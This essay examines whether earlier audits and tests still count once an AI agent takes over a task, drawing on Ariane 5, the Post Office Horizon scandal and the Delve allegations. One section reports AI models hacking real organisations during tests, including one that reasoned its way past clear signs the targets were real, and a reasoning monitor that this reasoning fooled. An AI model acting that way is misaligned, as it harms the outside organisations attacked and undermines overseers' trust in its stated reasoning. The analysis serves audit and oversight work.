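In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. These audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects, such as addiction to AI. They would include cases where an agent damages a user's property or someone steals user data, whether or not the amounts were material to anyone's accounts.

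The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from the lowest, where auditors depend heavily on information from the company, to the highest, where they could rule out "materially significant deception" by it. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider the top two not yet feasible. The levels measure how confident an auditor can be in a finding, not how much harm a fault must do to be material. An auditor could be almost certain that an agent makes a mistake in 0.5% of cases and still have to decide whether that error rate is acceptable.

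Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold, and major events such as new releases and serious incidents to prompt a fresh review. For an agent, this has an advantage over a limit on annual losses, because a new model can prompt a review before it has made any wrong payments. It also creates a new materiality problem, because someone has to decide which changes are large enough to require a review. If every edit to a prompt cancelled the last audit, no finding would last long, but a single sentence in a prompt can change which invoices the agent pays.

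### Fixed thresholds or judgement

A fixed threshold is easy to check and hard to dispute. If the auditor sets a $1 million limit before seeing the errors, a manager can't easily persuade the auditor afterwards that $1.5 million is unimportant. Fixed thresholds would also make audits more comparable. The SEC staff note that the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting standards, knew of a study that found auditors' materiality judgements were not uniform. Fixed thresholds are also more practical for agents, because software can stop payments at a dollar limit but can't easily apply a test based on what a reasonable investor would think.

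The board still rejected a general formula, reasoning that none could include everything an experienced person would consider. A known limit also invites abuse. If errors below 5% never counted, managers could inflate profit by 4.9%, and the SEC staff think investors would care about that. *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* (Thomson Reuters, 2024) reports that experts at a 2024 meeting of an SEC advisory committee saw no need to change the staff's guidance, although the headline adds that people may need better training in applying it. One of the experts, Lynn Turner, was the bulletin's architect and therefore hardly neutral.

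Judgement can also make a threshold more lenient. Suppose the invoice company's profit falls to $4 million in one bad year, which would put a 5% threshold at $200,000. The FRC lets auditors use a normal level of profit, based on past results, when something exceptional has reduced this year's figure. The auditor could then keep the threshold at $1 million, and a $600,000 error would fall below it although it equals 15% of the year's profit. This may be right if the fall came from a warehouse fire that won't recur, but it is harder to defend if the agent's own errors contributed.

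The two approaches conflict less if action is required at a fixed limit and judgement can only make the test stricter. The company could have software stop the agent once confirmed errors reach $50,000 in a day, without waiting for anyone to decide whether they are material. Below that limit, a person would still consider what kind of error each one was. A single $900 payment to an account the supplier never registered deserves attention the same day, because the next one may be for $9,900.

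## Documented failures: what was assured and what went wrong

The invoice company is invented, but real organisations have also relied on tests, audits and certificates that did not support the conclusions they drew. The causes differ. In a failed transfer, the original examination was sound, but somebody applied its result to a system, period or question it did not cover. In a poor audit, the auditor examined the right thing badly. In a case of deceit, somebody fabricated or hid evidence.

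Each cause needs a different remedy. If the invoice company's auditor judges the agent by a good test of the old matching program, comparing the two systems will reveal the mistake. The comparison won't help if the auditor tested the agent on only ten easy invoices, or if the vendor made up the results, because the paperwork then lists the right system and year. A single case can also have several causes, and sometimes nobody gave any assurance.

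### Ariane 5 and the software from Ariane 4

The clearest example of assurance failing to transfer comes from engineering reviews rather than an audit. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded less than a minute after its engine ignited. Furniss reported for FlightGlobal that it was carrying four science satellites worth more than $500 million. The European and French space agencies set up the independent Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, whose report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the accident to software that had worked on every flight of the previous model, Ariane 4.

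The software ran in a unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One part aligned the unit before launch and had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier rockets, keeping it running allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment, a feature the launch team used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need this feature, but the developers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

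Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. A number that depended on this speed became too large for its 16-bit variable, which could hold values only up to 32,767. The program treated this as an equipment fault and shut the unit down. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then processed the failed unit's error data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

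The developers had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error. They protected only four, because they wanted to use no more than 80% of the computer's capacity. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal one, because they reasoned that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true on Ariane 4, so further successful Ariane 4 flights would only have confirmed it.

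The supplier also tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 required. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit against that trajectory. The project had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

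According to Furniss, the manager of the satellite project said that management had refused to approve a system test of the Ariane 4 equipment. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board was less critical of the decision to leave the units out of the simulations. It accepted the technical reasons, such as the difficulty of generating precise enough test signals, but saw a "definite risk" in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

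As with the PCAOB's check that assumed positive amounts, the same software was running in different circumstances. The backup had the same flaw, as a second agent running on the same model probably would.

The board thought that specifications should have to state the operating limits of critical equipment, because such a statement would have exposed the mismatch. It also wanted reviewers to consider the substance of the arguments instead of checking that someone had done the required verifications. The invoice agent's vendor could similarly state, for example, that it tested the agent only on invoices in English and never on part deliveries. The company's auditor could then compare those limits with the invoices the company receives.

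### Horizon and the accounts of individual branches

Branches of the UK's Post Office, a state-owned company, record their transactions in a computer system called Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied and ran. When Horizon showed that a branch should have had more cash than it did, the Post Office often blamed the sub-postmaster who ran the branch. *The Post Office IT scandal* (Christie, 2022) reports that the Post Office prosecuted 736 people between 2000 and 2013. In 2019, the High Court found that errors in Horizon could cause the kind of shortfall for which the Post Office had prosecuted many of them.

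A technical appendix to the judgment (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2019) describes a simple error. A clerk scanned two pouches of cash on arrival, but Horizon recorded the second pouch twice, so the branch appeared to be £80 short. This could happen when a clerk pressed the "previous" key during or just after a scan. In February 2007, a faulty software release left 49 branches with a cash imbalance when they sent money back. The Post Office told the court that the system had detected this problem automatically, but the judge disagreed, citing 526 help desk calls about it.

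Ernst & Young (now EY) audited the Post Office's accounts. Its *Management letter for the year ended 27 March 2011* (2011) describes weaknesses in the controls over Horizon Online, a new version of its Horizon system that the Post Office introduced during 2010. The table shows some of the results.

| Sample | Finding |
|---|---|
| 25 accounts with access to the tools that install automated changes | 11 should not have had this access, and nine of these belonged to former Fujitsu employees |
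| 30 changes to Horizon Online | The Post Office had kept no evidence of testing any of them |
| The ten of those changes that affected branch counters | The Post Office had kept no evidence of approving their release to branches |

Fujitsu may have tested the changes even though the records are missing, and the findings don't show that any branch's accounts were wrong. But the weaknesses were in general IT controls, so they made it harder to rely on any earlier test of Horizon. Ernst & Young also warned in the letter that it had examined controls only to help it form an opinion on the company's accounts as a whole. It told the Post Office not to rely on the work to show that there were no other weaknesses.

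### From reliable controls to theft

The Post Office went much further. Its reasoning appears in Royal Mail's *Update on Post Office Limited Horizon Controls and Relationship with Fujitsu* (2024), a paper written in December 2011 for the audit committee of Royal Mail, then the Post Office's parent, and made public in 2024. It states that Ernst & Young had found weaknesses but, after additional testing, could rely on the system's controls. It then lists Horizon's passwords, transaction records and reconciliations, and says the Post Office is "fully confident" in the system. It adds that, because of these controls, the Post Office does not believe the branch balances were corrupt and remains satisfied that the missing money was stolen.

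Ernst & Young relied on the controls as part of an audit of the whole company, and such an audit can reach the right conclusion even when the accounts of individual branches are wrong. Suppose an auditor sets materiality at £5 million, and Horizon creates false shortages of £10,000 in 400 branches. The errors total £4 million, so the auditor could correctly conclude that the company's accounts are free of material error, even though each of the 400 sub-postmasters would face a demand for £10,000 they didn't owe.

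As further support, the Royal Mail paper cites the Post Office's consistent success in court "on the facts of the Horizon transaction logs". But if a bug had created a false shortage, the logs would contain it too. Guilty pleas were not necessarily independent evidence either. Christie notes that many people pleaded guilty to fraud to avoid prosecution for theft and in the hope of staying out of prison.

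The paper also counts secure user accounts and records of each user's activity among the key controls. A review that followed up Ernst & Young's findings, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), reported that sub-post office staff often shared accounts and passwords. Where they did, the records could not show who had made an entry.

At least one auditor tried to warn the Post Office about Horizon. The BBC's *Ex-Post Office chair was told of IT risks in 2011* describes a handwritten note by Alice Perkins, then the chair, which says that Angus Grant of Ernst & Young raised concerns about the system at a meeting in September 2011. Perkins told the public inquiry that she had not connected them with the prosecutions. Grant's concern was about the company's accounts, so someone at the Post Office had to ask what it meant for the people being prosecuted.

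### Reviews of earlier reviews

By 2014, the Post Office had collected years of reports and certificates about Horizon, and it asked Deloitte to assess them as it prepared its response to the sub-postmasters' allegations. Deloitte's draft report, *Horizon* (2014), states that the reviewers read documents and spoke to staff but tested no controls and did not check the quality of the earlier reports. They found that independent examiners had tested only the features concerned with security, daily operations and system changes. During the review, the Post Office discovered that one of the features the examiners had not tested did not work as described.

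The Post Office could not provide any assurance work on how Fujitsu had originally built and tested the system before 2010. Deloitte therefore assumed that every later change had been properly approved and tested, and that the controls had stayed the same throughout the system's life. An auditor who reuses an old test has to verify both assumptions, and Ernst & Young had given specific reasons to doubt them in a letter three years earlier.

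Deloitte's draft included no further test of Horizon's calculations. Deloitte stated its assumptions, so a reader who took the draft as proof that Horizon had always been reliable would have been responsible for the failed transfer of assurance.

From 2012, Ernst & Young also tested Fujitsu's IT controls under ISAE 3402, the international standard for reports similar to SOC 1. In *Control themes and observations*, on the audit for the year to March 2012, the firm had said it planned to rely on such a report if Fujitsu commissioned one. That was a normal and efficient way to audit the company's accounts. A later report of this kind, covering April to December 2017, accompanies a system description by Fujitsu (2026) and contains a favourable opinion on IT infrastructure services such as backups, networks, access and program changes.

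The opinion excludes the companies that provided the wider network and depends on controls at the Post Office that the auditors did not evaluate. It was intended only for Fujitsu, the Post Office and the Post Office's auditors. It covers how Fujitsu ran the infrastructure, not whether Horizon calculated branch balances correctly.

An audit opinion on the current version of a system is little evidence of how it worked in earlier years. The Post Office's *Email chain between Ben Foat, Tim Parker, Tim Franklin and others* summarises the judge's view that the original Horizon and the first online version were not robust, while a later version, HNG-A, was relatively robust. Someone who tested HNG-A thoroughly could have given an honest, favourable opinion on it, but that opinion would have been no evidence against a sub-postmaster whose shortage arose in 2005.

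### Who was at fault at the Post Office

It is still unclear whether the external audits were also poor. The FRC's *Investigation regarding the audits of Post Office Limited by Ernst & Young* (2025) announced an investigation into the firm's audits for the financial years 2015 to 2018. The BBC's *EY faces investigation over Post Office Horizon audit* reports that the FRC will focus particularly on matters related to Horizon, and that EY promised to cooperate fully. The FRC does not appear to have published an outcome by early December 2026. The public inquiry can't answer the question because it deliberately excluded the role of external auditors, according to PQ Magazine's *EY to be investigated over Post Office audits*.

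Christie, a former IT auditor for an insurer, puts much of the blame on the internal auditors, who worked first for Royal Mail and later for the Post Office. Their job was to give the board independent assurance that managers were handling risks properly. The Post Office's current rules give its internal auditors "unfettered access to staff, data and systems", which Christie considers normal for the profession. Christie thinks the auditors ignored clear warning signs for two decades, possibly because neither organisation had enough competent IT auditors. This is one practitioner's judgement, but it is consistent with the amount of evidence about bugs in Fujitsu's own records, which the court later used.

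Whatever the FRC decides, the assurance failed to transfer, because even a perfect audit of the company's accounts could not have shown that a particular sub-postmaster was a thief. To find that out, an investigator would have had to examine the branch's own transactions and look for errors in Horizon as well as for theft.

The court also found that the Post Office and Fujitsu had used remote access to branch terminals without the sub-postmasters' knowledge. The sub-postmasters therefore couldn't suggest to investigators that someone else might have accessed their terminals, which weakened a check on the records.

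### The allegations against Delve

Ernst & Young and Deloitte did the work described in their reports on Horizon, however others interpreted it. In March 2026, an anonymous writer claimed that some SOC 2 reports had no real examination behind them (DeepDelver, 2026). The article, *Delve*, accused the startup Delve, which sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, of producing fake evidence. It also accused Delve of writing auditors' conclusions for firms that approved them without proper checks, and of skipping major requirements while telling clients they had met every requirement.

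Delve denies this. On 20 March it called the article "misleading" and said that only independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports, according to jcmunera, a compliance practitioner's blog. Delve says it supplies templates, which its customers are responsible for reviewing and completing. These early accounts do not settle the dispute.

The same text reportedly appeared in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. According to the blog Development Corporate, it included grammatical errors and sentences that made no sense. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because SOC 2 reports normally share a lot of standard wording and a badly written template would spread its mistakes to every report. The repeated errors do suggest that nobody read the text carefully. Identical test results for companies with different systems, or conclusions dated before the auditor had seen any evidence, would be harder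 to explain.

If the allegations are true, the customers' customers had no assurance to transfer, and the checks that protect against a failed transfer would not have helped them. Suppose a dishonest vendor gives the invoice company a fabricated report that names the agent, covers all of 2026, includes processing integrity and lists no deviations. The company's auditor compares the report's period, product and controls with what the audit needs and finds no mismatch, because the forger chose those details to fit.

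The auditor would need evidence from outside the report. The audit firm can confirm whether it issued the report, and a licensing body can confirm that the firm exists and is allowed to do such work. The auditor could also ask the vendor for the records behind one or two tests, such as the dates it closed former employees' accounts. These records are harder to forge than the words "no deviations noted" because they have to be consistent with each other.

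Even if Delve's account is right, customers may want to know how much the auditors did beyond accepting what the software gave them. An independent, licensed auditor can still do too little, in which case the problem would be poor auditing rather than deceit.

Before the dispute was resolved, three of Delve's clients, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, announced that they were moving to its competitors, according to a newsletter from Inc. Their departure doesn't prove the allegations, since a company might leave because its own customers no longer trust the reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications are flawed, companies that relied on them may bear the liability. Some of those companies may have good security even if their reports were fabricated, since a fabricated report shows only that nobody properly examined that security.

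### Anthropic's agents and the missing isolation

None of these cases involves an AI agent that caused harm. Anthropic has documented several cases that do, though they occurred during tests of hacking skills rather than in a company's accounts. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and revised its explanation of the others.

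The same outside partner had built all four test environments. Each model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. Outsiders were therefore unknowingly relying heavily on the environments' isolation for protection.

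A prompt can't disconnect a computer from the internet, so somebody had to test the connection itself, for example by trying to reach an outside address before the exercise began. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately given a model internet access.

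Anthropic's accounts do not mention an audit opinion on the isolation, so there is no basis for calling these incidents audit failures. There is also no sign that the partner deceived anyone. People relied on a control that was not working and that, as far as is known, had no formal assurance.

### What the earlier tests of the models missed

Anthropic had also examined the models themselves before releasing them, but the results did not point to behaviour this serious. It had never given a model a hacking exercise in which some signs suggested a simulation, others suggested the real world, and no permitted solution existed. As with Ariane 5, the tests left out the conditions that mattered. Anthropic has since added such an exercise but expects that other gaps remain.

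The company first said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later decided that the models' statements alone did not justify such strong claims about what they believed. To test those statements, researchers restarted the models from various points in the record and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made one model, Claude Mythos 5, more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

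Researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the preceding events. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. A reviewer who read only the model's reasoning might have accepted its claim that the system was a simulation as an honest mistake. The invoice company's auditor faces the same problem with the agent's note "Quantity confirmed with buyer".

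Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after they have acted. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, but it would have caught the other incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional one. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that the systems were real. However, it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode, so its one good outcome, like one correct invoice, was a weak basis for trust.

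### Finding the fourth incident

Anthropic's search for incidents shows why auditors need to check that the records searched are complete. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought its models might have had internet access, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that belonged in that group. Anthropic noticed them in August while preparing records for METR, an outside research organisation, and found the January incident among them. The July count was correct for the transcripts searched, but it did not show that there had been only three incidents.

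Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, far more than it thought likely to matter. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe or worse. This result is much stronger, but it still depends on the first scan detecting the signs and on Claude judging its own conduct correctly. METR agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

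The company has also tested newer models in a replica of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might therefore behave better in the real world, but Mythos 5 had wrongly called its surroundings simulated in the original exercise. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results outside the simulation, and auditors should be too.

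### No known case with an audited control and a harmful agent

No published case appears to describe a company that relied on an auditor's formal opinion about older controls when it used an agent, and was then harmed by that agent. The Copilot faults come close, because a review of customers' settings would have found nothing wrong, but no report says that anyone trusted Copilot with the affected data because of an auditor's opinion.

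The absence of published cases is weak evidence that such cases don't happen. Few outsiders see the documents needed to identify one. The report on Fujitsu's controls was restricted to three parties and became public only because of an official inquiry. A company that loses $3,000 on an invoice for pumps has little reason to publish the audit file. Investigations also take time. The FRC opened its case in 2025, seven years after the last of the audits it is examining, and companies have not been using agents for payments that long.

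Because cases are lacking, nobody can say how often assurance carried over from conventional systems fails for agents, or how much harm results. Vendors that sell new audits have an interest in making such failures sound common. Auditors may also be preventing these failures by retesting controls when an agent is introduced, as the standards require.

To document a case, an investigator would need the old audit opinion, proof that somebody relied on it instead of running a new test, and the date when the agent took over. They would also have to show that a new test would probably have revealed the fault. Ariane's investigators could do this because the same software failed again when they gave it the same flight data. But an agent may handle the pump invoice correctly the second time, or the supplier may have withdrawn the model. Without a record of the model version, the prompt and the documents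 behind each payment, the company might never learn whether a new test would have prevented the loss.

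## Deciding which existing evidence still counts for an agent

An auditor has to sign an opinion on the invoice company's 2026 accounts despite the lack of documented cases. The file holds years of test results, supplier reports and approvals, many of which predate the agent. The auditor has to decide item by item what to reuse, because reusing everything would leave the agent largely untested and retesting controls that haven't changed would waste money. The following procedure makes this easier by putting requirements from the auditing standards into a working order, though no standard sets out the procedure in this form.

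1. State the claim that the evidence has to support.
2. List the evidence on file that might bear on it.
3. Write down what each item assumed about the control, the risk and the circumstances.
4. Check whether those assumptions still hold, if possible from a source that the agent and its operators can't change.
5. Reuse the item, extend it with further tests, or replace it.

The auditor states the claim first because starting from the evidence makes it easy to find a claim that fits. A clean access review is good evidence that former employees can't log in, but an auditor can end up citing it in a summary as evidence that payments are under control.

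### Stating the claim

Nobody can test the claim that "the agent handles invoices properly". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable if the auditor can obtain the necessary records and the claim specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. Zhao adapts these conditions from ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard under which examiners check whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before they accept the work.

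For the invoice company, the four parts might look like this:

- The policy is version 4 of the payment rules, under which the company pays only for goods it ordered and received, at the agreed price, into the supplier's registered account.
- The claim covers every supplier payment the agent released in 2026.
- The records are the orders as the buyers first issued them, the warehouse's delivery records and the bank statement. The agent can't edit any of them.
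- The claim is supported if the auditor's tests show, with 95% confidence, that wrong payments total less than $700,000.

The last part departs from Zhao's rule that one violation contradicts a claim about every action. Under that rule, the pump invoice alone would be enough to contradict the claim, even though the company overpaid by only $3,000. Zhao deliberately leaves out materiality and sampling, which a financial auditor has to add back. The $700,000 is the performance materiality from the earlier example.

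### Six items on file

The table applies the procedure to six items that the company's auditor is likely to hold.

| Evidence on file | What it assumed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's test of data-centre security | The same locked room protects the same equipment | Reuse |
| Access reviews | People use each permission for its intended purpose | Extend |
| Tests of program-change controls | Every relevant change goes through the company's approval process | Extend |
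| Test of the old matching program | That program still matches the invoices | Replace |
| The model supplier's SOC 2 report on security | The reader wants to know how the supplier protects data | Reuse for stored data, replace for payments |
| Managers' approval records | The manager compared the invoice with what arrived | Extend |

The data-centre test still counts if the auditor confirms that the payment system and delivery records are in the same room and that the company hasn't changed who can enter. The test does not cover the invoice copies that the agent's vendor keeps on a cloud host's servers, so the auditor needs the host's report for those.

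Access reviews remain good evidence about the accounts of buyers, clerks and former employees. For the agent's account, the auditor should also consider which permitted steps could combine to produce a wrong payment, such as amending an order and then releasing the money. The auditor can also use the agent's account in a test environment to try to change a delivery record. If the system blocks the change, that result stays valid longer than most evidence about an agent, because ordinary software enforces the block regardless of what the model outputs.

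The tests of program changes still cover the payment system, which the company's programmers change through the same process as before. They don't cover the prompt, the agent's memory or the supplier's model. Zhao would have each run's record identify the model and the versions of the tool definitions and of each surrounding control, such as the approval step, so that the deployed agent can be checked against the documented one. The auditor could compare these identifiers with the company's approved versions for a sample of payments. The identifiers wouldn't reveal server faults like Anthropic's, so the company also needs its regular test invoices.

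The old matching test provides no evidence about the agent's payments, although it is the most tempting item to reuse. If the agent took over on 1 April, the test can still support the roughly 50,000 payments that the program cleared from January to March. The test could also be useful if the company ran the program to check payments after the agent, once the auditor had confirmed that the program's version and the data it reads were the same as when it was tested. To test the agent itself, the auditor needs a new sample of payments and a separate set of hostile invoices.

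If the SOC 2 report covers the right service and period, it supports the claim that the model supplier protects the invoices it stores. It is not evidence that the agent paid the right amounts. The auditor should note this limit beside the report in the file, so that a colleague doesn't use the report as evidence for the payments next year.

Approval records show that a manager consented. They cover only the 2,000 payments above $10,000, which make up 1% of payments but more than a fifth of the money. The auditor can supplement them with the earlier tests of the approval screen and of managers' responses to planted errors. If managers approve most of the invoices with planted errors, the records show only that managers clicked "approve", and the auditor should stop relying on them as a control.

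### Records that could settle a claim

Zhao illustrates the method with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm states that a person approves every external email. Zhao narrows this claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, under a policy that requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the exact file beforehand. The agent keeps its own log, a separate server records the approvals, and a mail gateway records every email that leaves.

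For one email, all three records agree and the policy was followed. For another, the user clicked a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the approval server has no approval for it. If that server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim about March. A third email was sent during an hour for which the server lost its log, so nobody can tell whether an approval existed. Zhao calls this "undecidable" and reports the lost log as a separate problem. In the last case, the agent's validly signed log lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the same account. A person may have sent the fourth, so it is undecidable too.

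Zhao draws three conditions from the example, all of which apply to payments. One is coverage, which means evidence that no relevant action is missing. This evidence usually comes from a record that the agent and its operators don't write. The invoice company has such a record for payments because they all go through the bank. It may not have one for the agent's emails to suppliers or the notes in the agent's memory. The company could route the emails through a gateway that keeps its own log.

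Authorisation must also be tied to each action's arguments, here the supplier, the amount and the bank account. If the manager approved one payment of $15,000 for the pumps and each approval covers a single payment, this would expose the second payment as unapproved. It would not expose the inflated invoice, because the manager did approve $18,000 to that supplier. Zhao accepts that an approval can't show what the approver understood. The method also allows one approval for a defined batch, which may be better than hundreds of separate requests that managers stop reading.

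The remaining condition is completeness. Zhao treats it separately from integrity because a log with no altered entries may still be missing some. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's own software kept. A chain of digital fingerprints over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28. The sample is small, but it is unsurprising that the fingerprints detected nothing, because fingerprints computed from a false log will match it.

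### Why some claims can't be supported

Zhao also proves that some claims can't be supported without such evidence. The proofs apply to any "sound" rule, one that never classifies a false claim as supported or a true claim as contradicted. Suppose the claim is that a manager approved every payment. In one possible history, the agent makes payments A and B, both with approval. In another, it also makes payment C without approval and leaves it out of its log.

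The agent's log is identical in both histories, so a rule that uses only this log must return the same verdict for both. Since "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, a sound rule can only return "undecidable". Signing the log does not help, because the signed entries are also identical. The same is true if the agent's own interface is the only record of approvals, since a history in which the manager approved payment B and one in which nobody did could leave the same entries.

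Contradicting a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. One payment that certainly happened but has no approval in a complete approval log is enough to contradict the claim that every payment was approved. Supporting that claim requires records that would have revealed any unapproved payment.

These results depend on a simplified model in which the agent and the team that runs it may omit actions from their records but never invent them. In this model, independent record keepers, such as banks, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the team can't alter those records. The model also treats any approval that an independent system records under a signed-in account as coming from the account's holder.

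Each assumption can fail. An agent can log a check it never made, a warehouse clerk can type 120 instead of 100, and sub-post office staff shared passwords. A claim that rests only on the agent's log still can't be established, because the proof needs only the possibility of an unrecorded violation. But these failures make it riskier to accept a claim that seems to have good independent support. Zhao says the conditions are necessary but that sufficiency requires more, such as a gateway that no action can bypass.

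A sound rule is also stricter than an audit requires, because auditors accept a small risk of being wrong. The invoice company's auditor can get reasonable assurance by checking a sample of the 200,000 payments against the bank statement. Even a larger sample of log entries doesn't help if there is no independent record to check them against.

Zhao did not run an agent or test the method on real audits. It is unknown how often auditors would reach the right verdict with it or how long each claim would take.

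### Assurance about the model's developer

The invoice company can collect records of its own payments, but it can't inspect the model's developer. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels for such developers. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor can see and how much it has to take on trust.

| Level and duration | Access and evidence | What the audit could miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
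|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited: weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; written statements; interviews with key staff | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | Feasible, with early pilots done |
| 2, moderate: months or longer | Partial access to internals; samples of training and testing logs; decision and incident records; wider interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
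| 3, high: several years | Full access to models and training data; records of computing use; authority to examine any system or decision | Collusion; compromised monitoring or hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has anticipated | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

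Only the first level was clearly feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote. The estimated date for the second has passed, but no developer appears to have published an audit that meets all of its requirements. METR's investigation at Anthropic meets some of them, including access to staff and internal transcripts, but it concerns particular incidents. The dates for the upper levels depended on large investments starting soon, so they are closer to hopes than to a timetable.

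A first-level conclusion states how long the auditors looked and for what, for example that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At the second level, auditors would rerun some of the developer's tests and check that the examined model is the one customers receive. That check would be especially useful to the invoice company, which otherwise has to rely on the model's name to identify it.

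Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a first-level audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more. The upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. A laboratory can spread that cost over all its customers, while the invoice company would spend at least 1.5% of its annual profit on a first-level audit. But no level covers the company's prompt or permissions, so the company still has to test its own payments.

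### Applying the existing rules

People who agree on all six verdicts can still disagree about whether auditing needs new rules. SEC staff seem to favour the view that the existing principles are enough if auditors apply them properly. None of the six verdicts required a new principle, because auditors already have to ask whether a control, its data or its transactions have changed, and what a supplier's report covers. General rules also last longer than a list of AI risks, since a list written in 2026 may omit what agents do in 2029.

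The main drawback is that the result depends on what the auditor knows. An auditor who doesn't realise that a model can change under the same name will ask the usual questions about program changes and get truthful answers that don't reveal the change. In Brazel and Agoglia's experiment, auditors who knew less about complex systems raised their risk ratings but adapted their plans less well. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, add that AI auditing lacks the standardised tools, metrics and processes of established kinds of audit, and that developers often keep poor documentation. Two auditors may therefore follow the same principle but do very different work, and readers of their opinions may be unable to tell.

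### Adding criteria for AI

Written criteria reduce that dependence on the individual auditor. If a standard lists prompt injection, the examiner has to consider it, and customers can compare suppliers on the same list. The proposed SOC 2 criteria take this approach, as does AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's certification for agents. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine, an accounting software company, says it is the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate.

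*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes the AICPA's joint offering, which pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. The certification includes technical tests of agents, repeated quarterly. Quarterly testing is clearly better than a certificate that lasts three years. But if a vendor adopts a new model every month, four tests a year still leave at least eight of the twelve versions untested.

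Duplicated testing is the largest cost. Suppose a vendor has a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate and a separate AI certificate, and each examiner checks 25 former employees' accounts. The vendor pays for 75 checks of one control, and nobody has looked at the invoice company's prompt. If the accounts, period and requirements match, one examiner could use a single sample for all three. That would be a sensible transfer of assurance, and the vendor could spend the savings on testing the agent's behaviour.

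### Assurance for specific claims

A third approach attaches assurance to a particular claim about behaviour, such as the one about the company's payments in 2026. This approach answers the reader's question and makes the limits of the assurance visible. A reader who sees that the claim covers version 4 of the policy and payments in 2026 is less likely to apply it to version 5.

Zhao reports on a tool that detects agents with more permissions than their tasks need. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, the tool scored 0.654 on six data sources combined, but its scores on individual sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. A rule that flagged every agent scored 0.601 overall and did slightly better than the tool on two sources. A vendor that advertised only the combined score would give customers little idea of how well the tool would work on their own agents.

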